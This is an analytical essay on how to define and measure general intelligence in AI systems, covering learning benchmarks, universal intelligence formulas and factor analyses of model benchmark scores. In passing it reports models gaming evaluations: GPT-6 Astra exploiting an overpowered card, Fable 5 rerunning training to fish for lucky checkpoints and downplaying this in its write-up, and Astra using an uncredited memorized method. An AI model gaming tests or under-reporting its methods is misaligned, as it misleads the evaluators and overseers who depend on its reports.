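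*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet in the form of a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency but treats efficient learning as a manifestation of it. That seems about right, since a retired mathematician who has become slow to learn new subjects can still recognize a bad argument immediately, and it would be odd to say that her intelligence consists only of her ability to learn new things.

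### Training, conversation and lasting learning

"Learning" covers three things that a language model does very differently:

- Learning in training changes the network's internal values. It needs a lot of material, and its effects last.
- Learning within a conversation leaves those values alone. The model uses instructions, examples and results that are in its input, and without some form of storage it loses them when the conversation ends.
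- Lasting learning in use would make a system better at its job from one week to the next, as it does for a new employee.

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of learning within a single long session. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run that also involved much learning of this kind. Four agents that shared a memory and communicated through the game's chat wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times before killing the game's final dragon after 27 hours. They kept recovering from failures for more than a day, which is impressive. But the models had probably read much of the extensive writing about Minecraft, so the run is better evidence of persistence than of learning an unfamiliar game. On ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, a broader set of long practical tasks, the speed at which agents learn from their environment has doubled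 roughly every three months across generations of leading models.

Epoch AI tests something closer to lasting learning with the board game Earthborne Rangers, which it chose partly because the game is obscure. A model plays repeatedly and can take notes between attempts. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* calls this a proxy for the ability to "learn on the job". In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found little sign of learning, even over 30 games. Later that year, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games, by almost as much as people do.

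A model can score high on this test without improving. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Notes can carry only what a model can put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is deteriorating before she can say why, and a note saying "watch for deterioration" wouldn't give a colleague that ability. But any number of copies of a model can read the same notes, which is a great advantage.

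*A Definition of AGI* includes long-term memory storage among its ten abilities, so a system without it falls short of that standard. Henry Molaison's case makes it hard to treat lasting learning as a strict requirement for general intelligence. Brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new memories of facts and events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, and nobody concluded that he had lost his general intelligence. He had lost much of his ability to extend it, though, and couldn't have learned a new profession. Similarly, a model that can't retain anything may be generally intelligent in what it can work out today, but it is a poor replacement for a worker who has to learn the job.

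### Inventing a training method

Learning a game still means discovering rules that somebody else made. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, models instead have to invent a new technique and learn from their own experiments whether it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. They had to invent a method of further training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

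On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers accounted for the slowdown and excluded what was outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until they got a better result by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

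GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before the researchers had finished, and both showed signs of having memorized details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO" but never credited the method. Astra may have scored higher because it has more research ability, is a better engineer, or only remembered the answer, so its score can't show that newer models are better at inventing. The test was contaminated by a memorized idea rather than a memorized test item. The result is still evidence about engineering, because Astra knew the method and didn't match the published gain. Fable 5 didn't match it either when the researchers gave it the paper. To test invention in newer models, Epoch AI will need a method that appeared after the models' training data ends.

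This standard is arguably too high, since SDPO is a published success and many human researchers with the same chips and instructions would have found nothing. No group of people attempted the task, so the 15% doesn't show how far the models are from a typical researcher, and it covers only one method. Other experiments had similar results, though. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran its own tests of autonomous research, also without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

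Models can find a new algorithm for 3-SAT but not a better way to train a network, and one likely reason is the difference in feedback. Lean can check exactly whether a proof works, while a training run takes hours and its score depends partly on luck, so the model has to judge from a few noisy results which idea deserves another try. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents were bad at this. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When they received criticism, they added caveats to their existing findings.

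## Generality, and who chooses the range of tasks

A system can learn quickly and still be able to learn only a few kinds of thing. Judging how general it is means keeping three properties apart:

- Breadth: how many kinds of task the system can do.
- Depth: how well it does them.
- Transfer: whether learning one task helps it with another.

Pigeons can have depth with very little breadth. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) cites an experiment in which pigeons learned within 15 to 30 days to recognize breast cancer on microscope slides with up to 95% accuracy. The pooled judgments of four birds were about as good as a specialist's. Ng calls this real intelligence, but local to one concept, and considers intelligence more general when it covers a wider range of concepts.

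A system can also have breadth without transfer. A computer with a separate program for each type of question in an IQ test might get a respectable score, but it would be almost useless at anything else. To detect this, Majumdar proposes giving a system practice on some tasks, then comparing it on new ones with an otherwise identical system that had no practice. If the practised system does no better, it has only a collection of separate skills. The test is expensive to run on a large language model because it requires training a second model without the practice.

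Breadth is hard to measure because someone first has to decide which tasks to count. Researchers have proposed counting every environment that a computer could simulate, the tasks that people do, or the tasks that matter in an economy.

### All computable environments

The widest of these ranges comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who turned their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments into a formula:

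Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (the agent): anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ (an environment): the rules, possibly involving chance, that determine what the agent observes and what reward it gets. The rewards define the goal.
- E: all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
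- V(π, μ): the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ): the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)): the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π): the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

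Suppose there are only two environments. One is "Switch", which rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, and the other is a board game. The shortest program for Switch is 3 bits long, and the shortest for the board game is 8 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) One agent specializes in the board game, and the other is a simple learner.

| Agent | Reward in Switch (weight 1/8) | Reward in the board game (weight 1/256) | Υ |
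|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.029 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 |

The learner scores nearly four times as high, although it plays the game badly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

They also suggest that people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Anyone who treats people as the paradigm of general intelligence could reject the measure for that reason. A high score also wouldn't guarantee competence on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, because an ordinary self-driving system starts out knowing far more about roads.

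Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. To find K, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure can't be applied directly to real agents. Researchers can instead test an agent on a sample of environments and use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence, though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

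### How the reference machine changes the score

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A different machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines, but each bit doubles or halves a task's weight. Suppose the new machine has the board game's rules built in, so that the game takes 3 bits and Switch takes 8. The specialist now scores 0.126 and the learner 0.016, which reverses their order.

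Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be much worse. In one example, an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, an agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities. They also proved that changing the weighting can bring AIXI's score close to zero, or bring the score of an agent that does nothing close to the maximum. The paper calls the measure, which Hutter co-invented, "entirely subjective".

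However, they chose these weightings to cause problems, and they describe the machines behind their main proofs as unnatural. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and the later proofs don't refute that. There is still no good account of which machines are natural. One proposal is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Even when every computable environment is included, the result depends on a human decision about how much each one counts.

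### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people think a mathematical result rules out general intelligence. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three cards, which makes eight possible rules. A learner sees the first two numbers and guesses the third. Two rules always remain, one that gives the third card 0 and one that gives it 1. If all eight rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time.

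The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, generalise this. No method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem equally likely. Majumdar concludes that nothing can be good at learning in general, only at learning from a particular distribution of tasks.

Hernández-Orallo answers that the condition about equal likelihood is implausible for real problems, because it treats a problem and its opposite as equally common, as if the sun were as likely to stay down tomorrow as to rise. Real problems come from physical laws and living things, which produce regularities that are very rare among all the possibilities. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, so nearly all of them have no pattern worth learning. Legg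 and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Majumdar is still right that a learner needs assumptions that suit its world, but this is a small concession because nothing could learn in a world without patterns. Failing to learn there does not count against a system's intelligence, just as failing to translate random letters does not count against someone's French.

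### Whether people are generalists

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and said that brains are "in fact extremely general".

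LeCun and three colleagues set out his side two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). According to The Decoder, they answer Hassabis that even under ideal conditions the brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. Arithmetic supports them. A rule that turns 100 yes-or-no facts into a verdict must cover 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so applying one would require memorizing the verdict for every combination, which no brain could do.

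No computer could either, so this is a weak reason to call people specialised. If every physical system is specialised, the word no longer distinguishes a person from a pocket calculator. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports a similar objection from LeCun's critics, that people can be generalists without being the best at every task.

Hassabis's main argument has a similar weakness. *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash* describes his comparison of the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. A home computer approximates a Turing machine too, but it can't do anything until someone programs it. The comparison is about what a brain could compute with the right instructions, but whether the brain could find those instructions itself matters more for intelligence.

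LeCun then said he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level", because people are extremely specialised. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. Both men could accept that people adapt very well within a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

They could still disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to specialise, and propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps in human ability. A single system that could learn all of that would be general in most ordinary senses of the word, though someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

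### Human tasks and paid work

Judging generality by the tasks people do fits the idea that people are the paradigm of general intelligence, and it leaves out patternless problems. But there is no natural way to count human tasks. A tester who divides mathematics into forty tasks and counts comforting a friend as one will find a language model much broader than a tester who does the reverse.

Tasks can be weighted by the hours people work on them and what they are paid, which are weights that AI researchers didn't invent. These are the right weights for studying how AI will affect jobs, but they're much less suitable for measuring intelligence. They include looking after a child when a nursery does it for money, but not when a parent does it. AI also changes prices. If it makes translation nearly free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, so a system's measured breadth could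 shrink because it got good at translating.

I'd therefore use human tasks to compare a machine's mind with ours, paid work to predict its effect on employment, and the set of all computable environments mainly for theory.

### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that systems should do well at many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and that a real property called intelligence explains the results. They keep only the first. Part of their evidence is that people didn't consistently prefer answers from models with higher scores on ARC-AGI puzzles. That's a reason to doubt that the puzzles predict usefulness, though people's preferences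 are also an imperfect measure of ability.

They first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then point out that two models can have the same average when one fails only easy tasks and the other only hard ones. To deal with this, they add a measure of how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

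Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the model completes, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. Suppose model A completes every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, while model B completes half the tasks at every level up to 4. Their total success is the same, but S is twice as large for B, so A counts as twice as general. That seems right, because B can do hard things in some areas but fails at easy things in others.

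The formula gives misleading results when the models differ in overall ability. Model C, which completes every task up to difficulty 8, can do everything A can and much more. But its generality score is only one-eighth of A's, because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. The formula is useful for comparing models whose total success is similar, but it can't replace a measure of ability.

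Dhar and colleagues also leave the choice of tasks open. They ask for a diverse and representative sample, but someone has to decide what it should represent. Dropping intelligence as an explanation has a drawback too, because if a common ability lies behind a model's successes, those successes are a reason to expect it to succeed on tasks that nobody has tried. Whether such an ability exists is a question about how scores on different tasks correlate.

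### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar argues that any claim of AGI must specify its tasks, basing this on a set of theorems he published in January 2026. His definition of AGI requires breadth, transfer, robustness and several other properties. Most of the theorems have limited practical consequences, although they sound alarming.

One argument that generality is relative uses a system and two task distributions. The first contains only a task the system does well, and the second only a task it does badly, so the system passes on the first and fails on the second. But any person would also pass on one and fail on the other if the tasks were chosen this way, and a distribution with only one task can't measure breadth.

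Another theorem is meant to show that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. But its proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows 5% failures and a system currently has none, it loses its status only when more than 5% of the tasks are replaced with ones it fails. A system that already fails 4% would lose its status after a change of just over 1%, but a small change in the questions can also make anyone close to a pass mark fail a test.

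His argument against universal robustness wrongly counts any failure as a violation, even though his own definition allows some failures.

Majumdar also argues that no program can certify AGI, even one that the AI runs on itself. He says this undermines plans for AI systems to improve themselves by checking that each successor is general. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem depends on the fact that some programs never stop. Majumdar's agents have limited time, so a tester can run them and see what they do. Testing a sample of tasks doesn't give a proof, but engineers rarely have proofs for other things they rely on. If an agent passes 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the stated distribution, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about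 0.3% of the tasks in that distribution.

He is still right to demand that people state the distribution of tasks. The 0.3% figure applies only to tasks like those in the sample, and real users may bring very different ones.

### Uneven breadth in current agents

The choice of tasks can matter even within a single occupation. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at checking training runs but only 25% of the time at complex inference coding. If nine-tenths of a job were monitoring and the rest were this kind of coding, the agents would succeed at about 74% of it. If the proportions were reversed, the same agents would succeed at about 30%.

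Breadth may not explain all of the gap between 79% and 25%, since the coding could also be harder. But a manager who had only seen the agents monitor training runs would badly overestimate how much of the other work they could take over.

Physical tasks raise the same problem. Suppose a language model controls a humanoid robot on ten tasks and succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. This result would count under a definition of AGI based on all paid work, since many jobs are physical, but not under one that covers only intellectual work.

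The result would be evidence of transfer if the model learned to control the robot mainly from what it already knew about bodies, objects and computer code. If its developers had trained it on similar simulations, the result would be evidence of one more skill. The total also doesn't measure how broad that skill is, because a model could get 60% by always succeeding at six of the ten tasks and failing at the other four, or by succeeding about six times in ten at each.

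## Whether abilities share one general factor

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single ability underlies people's success at different kinds of task. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the tests correlate positively, the positive manifold. (A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help.) Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50 and mention similar patterns in dogs, orangutans and deer. Language models' scores often correlate even more strongly, but those correlations are harder to interpret.

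### How to extract a general factor

Suppose 1,000 people take four tests. A researcher rescales the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person, and the total across the four tests is now 4. She then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most between people. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance measures how well a single number summarizes all four scores.

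If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the best weights are equal, and the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

The plain sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance, and this rule divides the variance by k. Dividing again by the total variance, which is also k, gives the formula. The first component accounts for about 92% of the variance in four tests that correlate at 0.90, and about 57% in four that correlate at 0.43. When the correlations are unequal, putting their average into the formula gives the lowest possible share.

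The number of tests also affects the percentage of variance that the first component explains. With four uncorrelated tests, it would still explain 25%, while with twelve tests that correlate at 0.43, it explains only 48%. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests therefore aren't directly comparable.

Factor analysis is a related method that divides each score into a shared part and a part specific to the test:

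score = loading × g + specific part

The general factor, g, is the single dimension that captures most of what the tests share. In people, it usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is all that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that the choice of method matters because principal components have no separate term for measurement error or for a test's quirks, such as an odd answer format, and so include both.

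Researchers often need more than one factor to account for the scores. To decide how many to keep, they commonly use parallel analysis. They generate random scores, extract factors from them, and keep only the real factors that are larger than the random ones. They can then rotate the factors, which redistributes the shared variance among them without changing how well they fit the scores, much as a boat's position can be given as distances north and east of a harbour or as distances along the coast and out to sea. Rotation can turn one large factor and two small ones into three of similar size, so the size of the largest factor depends partly on which rotation the researcher chooses.

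### A summary or a cause

Every general factor summarises the correlations between tests, but Spearman also thought that something like mental energy caused them. *More Than “Just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for this distinction. A reflective factor is a cause that affects the scores, as the temperature of a room affects several thermometers. A formative factor is an index that researchers compute from the scores, like a consumer price index. Prices often rise together and the index is useful, but it doesn't cause them to rise.

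In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test draws on 50 elements picked at random, and the score is their sum. Two tests will share about 25 elements, so their correlation will be about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between people's scores on real tests. The first component of four such tests would account for 62.5% of the variance, although the model includes no general ability.

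Two later theories also explain the correlations between abilities without a general cause. According to mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities that start out unrelated help each other grow. A child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches her more words. Over years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to get ahead in others. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's model, but it replaces random overlap with a few processes that many different tests need, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind. Someone with poor attention therefore loses marks on all of those tests. The theory includes several such processes, and no single one explains every correlation, though a defender of g might still call attention a general ability.

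### The case for a causal g

Defenders of a causal g reply that one cause is the simplest explanation for so many correlations. They also point out that if g were an accident of the tests psychologists happened to choose, different sets of tests should produce different g's. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues checked this in *Just one g* (2004) with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. The participants took three sets of tests designed by different psychologists. One set included spelling and mechanical knowledge, another paper folding and family trees, and the third arranging pictures into a story. The researchers extracted a g from each set separately, and the three g's correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

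*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reviews the rest of the case for a general factor, g. People's g scores predict their education, job performance and health, and researchers have found evidence of a similar factor in mice. Arthur Jensen identified g with the speed or efficiency of the brain's processing, and others have identified it with a particular network of brain regions.

The result in *Just one g* is strong evidence that g depends little on the choice of tests, but Thomson's model also predicts this result. If each test draws on 50 of his 100 elements, two sets of fifteen tests will each use most elements about equally often, so both totals will nearly measure the sum of all 100. The totals would correlate at about 0.94, and the general factors, which leave out what is specific to each test, at close to 1. *Just one g* makes a related criticism of some earlier studies, which extracted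 g from the same tests by several methods and found that the results agreed. A theorem from 1938 shows that they almost had to, because any two positively weighted sums of many positively correlated scores are nearly the same.

Successful prediction doesn't show that g is a cause either, since a good index can predict outcomes without causing them. Defenders of a causal g can fairly answer that Thomson's model requires each test to use a large part of the mind, which is hard to believe for a simple reaction-time task. Sarraf and colleagues think both kinds of g exist, a reflective one associated mainly with fluid intelligence and a formative one associated mainly with crystallised intelligence. Their evidence is indirect, and they describe the sign of a formative g in their data as weak.

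### Factor analyses of AI models

A positive manifold among AI models therefore wouldn't show what caused it. Several groups have looked for such a manifold by treating each model as a test-taker. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used early models such as GPT-3 and tasks from HELM, a broad set of benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac used openly available models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Kearns used a later and larger collection from the same site. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took their scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used the data behind its index of AI capabilities. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, in *The Rise and Fall of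 G in AGI*, used published scores of major models released between 2019 and 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
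| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis, with and without model size | One factor with 72% of the shared variance in the simplest version |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components | A first component with about half the variance, and a borderline second one |
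| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | A first component with 90% of the variance |

The data from Burnell and colleagues contain a strong general component as well as narrower ones. Their 27 tests correlated at 0.56 on average, so by the formula above, the first component would hold at least 58% of the variance. Their analysis spread this variance over three rotated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next words of a text) and reasoning. They concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic", but the three factors still correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51.

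Their best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which couldn't happen if both depended on a single ability. Still, the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly, as the researchers expected with only 29 models, nine of them versions of GPT-3.

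Ilić and Gignac had predicted four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. That model gave some quantities negative variances, which is impossible, so they settled on a general factor and a single extra one for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. Some of the tests had thousands of questions, so luck had little effect on their scores, but the correlation was still high among the six shortest tests, at 0.63. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and some were nearly interchangeable, such as a set of questions on law and ethics that correlated at 0.99 with a set of miscellaneous ones.

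They named the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a system has learned from training on the relevant material. Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement, which overstates their conclusion. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) does lean towards achievement. Correlations alone can't settle the question, since measures of achievement, such as grades in different school subjects, also correlate.

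Haznitrama and colleagues see their single factor as a sign that many benchmarks are redundant. They adapted three neuropsychological tests to look for abilities that the benchmarks miss. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on ordinary benchmarks, so the new tests mostly ranked the models in the same order. An image version of Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that psychologists use to measure fluid intelligence, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. But with ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation might still be strong.

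The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a pattern similar to the human one. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative. A general factor in models therefore needn't be the same thing as g in people, even if it's just as strong.

### Why models are an unusual population

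Language models differ from the people psychologists usually test, who grew up in different homes and were not designed to pass the tests. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they differ partly in how much of the same material they absorbed. A model that absorbed more will do better in history, law and arithmetic, even if nothing it learned about one subject helps it with another.

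Progress over time inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. Krakauer estimated this trend for each of five benchmarks and subtracted it, to compare each model with what was normal for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive.

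Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size, since models with more parameters (the adjustable values in the network) do better at most tasks. Kearns tested adding the number of parameters to the standard analysis and replacing its straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores can't rise above 100%. With both changes, the factor with 72% of the shared variance was replaced by three with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the curve alone gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor broke up because of the curve rather than the information about size.

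Kearns also adjusted each model's scores for its size in parameters, which lowered the average correlation between the tests only from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula, the first component of the 19 tests would then account for at least 51% of the variance, down from at least 66%, so size explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. However, the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training text, which might explain some of the rest.

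A practical test of several factors is whether they predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Kearns withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted the highest-scoring models' results on it. Predictions from several factors and size had a lower average error than predictions from principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

General ability could be real even if the general factor correlated perfectly with model size. Increasing a model's size could raise its general ability, or it could improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI describes a similar choice between a "deep" and a "contingent" world, which would produce about the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, one ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the contingent world, the abilities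 are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

Epoch AI's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models at one end are good as agents but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models furthest towards that end were all versions of Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the gains apparently didn't carry over fully to advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models, which may make the pattern look neater than it is.

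Counting models is difficult too, because many are slightly altered copies of others. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 and removed near-duplicates, partly by looking for similar names, until they had 591. Looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave much the same results, so the copies probably didn't create the general factor. Selection is harder to correct for because, as Kearns points out, companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and outsiders can't include the ones they held back.

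### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
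| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, companies mostly trained bigger models on more data, and their models improved at everything together. The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The first component for this period accounts for 64% of the variance, rather than the 57% the formula gives, because the correlations were unequal. Krakauer concludes that models have begun to specialise, and that AI is moving away from a single general ability and towards a wider variety of abilities.

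This is weak evidence, because the periods contain only three to eight models. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for his significance test, and none of his tests confirmed a second factor. When he added the models to one growing sample in order of release, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. He argues that the early models, which differ enormously from the later ones, hide the decline in the pooled data. That's possible, but the case for a decline still rests on the small samples.

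A drop in correlation like the one Krakauer found could also happen without any specialisation. By late 2024, the best models were close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so they differed little, and chance accounted for more of the differences. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability, and chance moves each score by about 3 points. If the models' true levels have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, the tests correlate at 10² ÷ (10² + 3²), or 0.92. If the standard deviation shrinks to 3 points, the correlation drops to 3² ÷ (3² + 3²), or 0.5.

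The periods also differ in length, which makes the comparison less fair. Krakauer treats the general trend within a period as negligible, but the second period lasted thirteen months and the third lasted six, and he estimates that scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year. Progress over time could therefore have raised the correlations more in the second period than in the third.

Krakauer looks for further signs of specialisation in what is left after he removes the general component. Among five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another, but removing the general component nearly guarantees a negative average. Each remaining score shows only how far the model is above or below its own average, and a model can't be above its own average on everything.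 For five tests that contribute equally, the average correlation is −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative because they may reflect narrower abilities beneath the general factor. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

Specialisation is plausible on other grounds. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, which roughly fits Epoch AI's second component. But these leads don't show that the general factor has weakened since 2023.

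### Generality within a single model

All of these studies compare models with one another, so their factors describe how models differ, whereas a claim of general intelligence is about what one system can do. Patterns across a group can be very different from patterns within one member. For example, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more.

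If four programs score 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% on every test in a large collection, the tests correlate perfectly and the first principal component accounts for all the variance, yet none of the programs can do much. If four other systems get full marks on every test, their scores don't vary, so there are no correlations to calculate and no general factor, even though each system is as general as the tests can detect.

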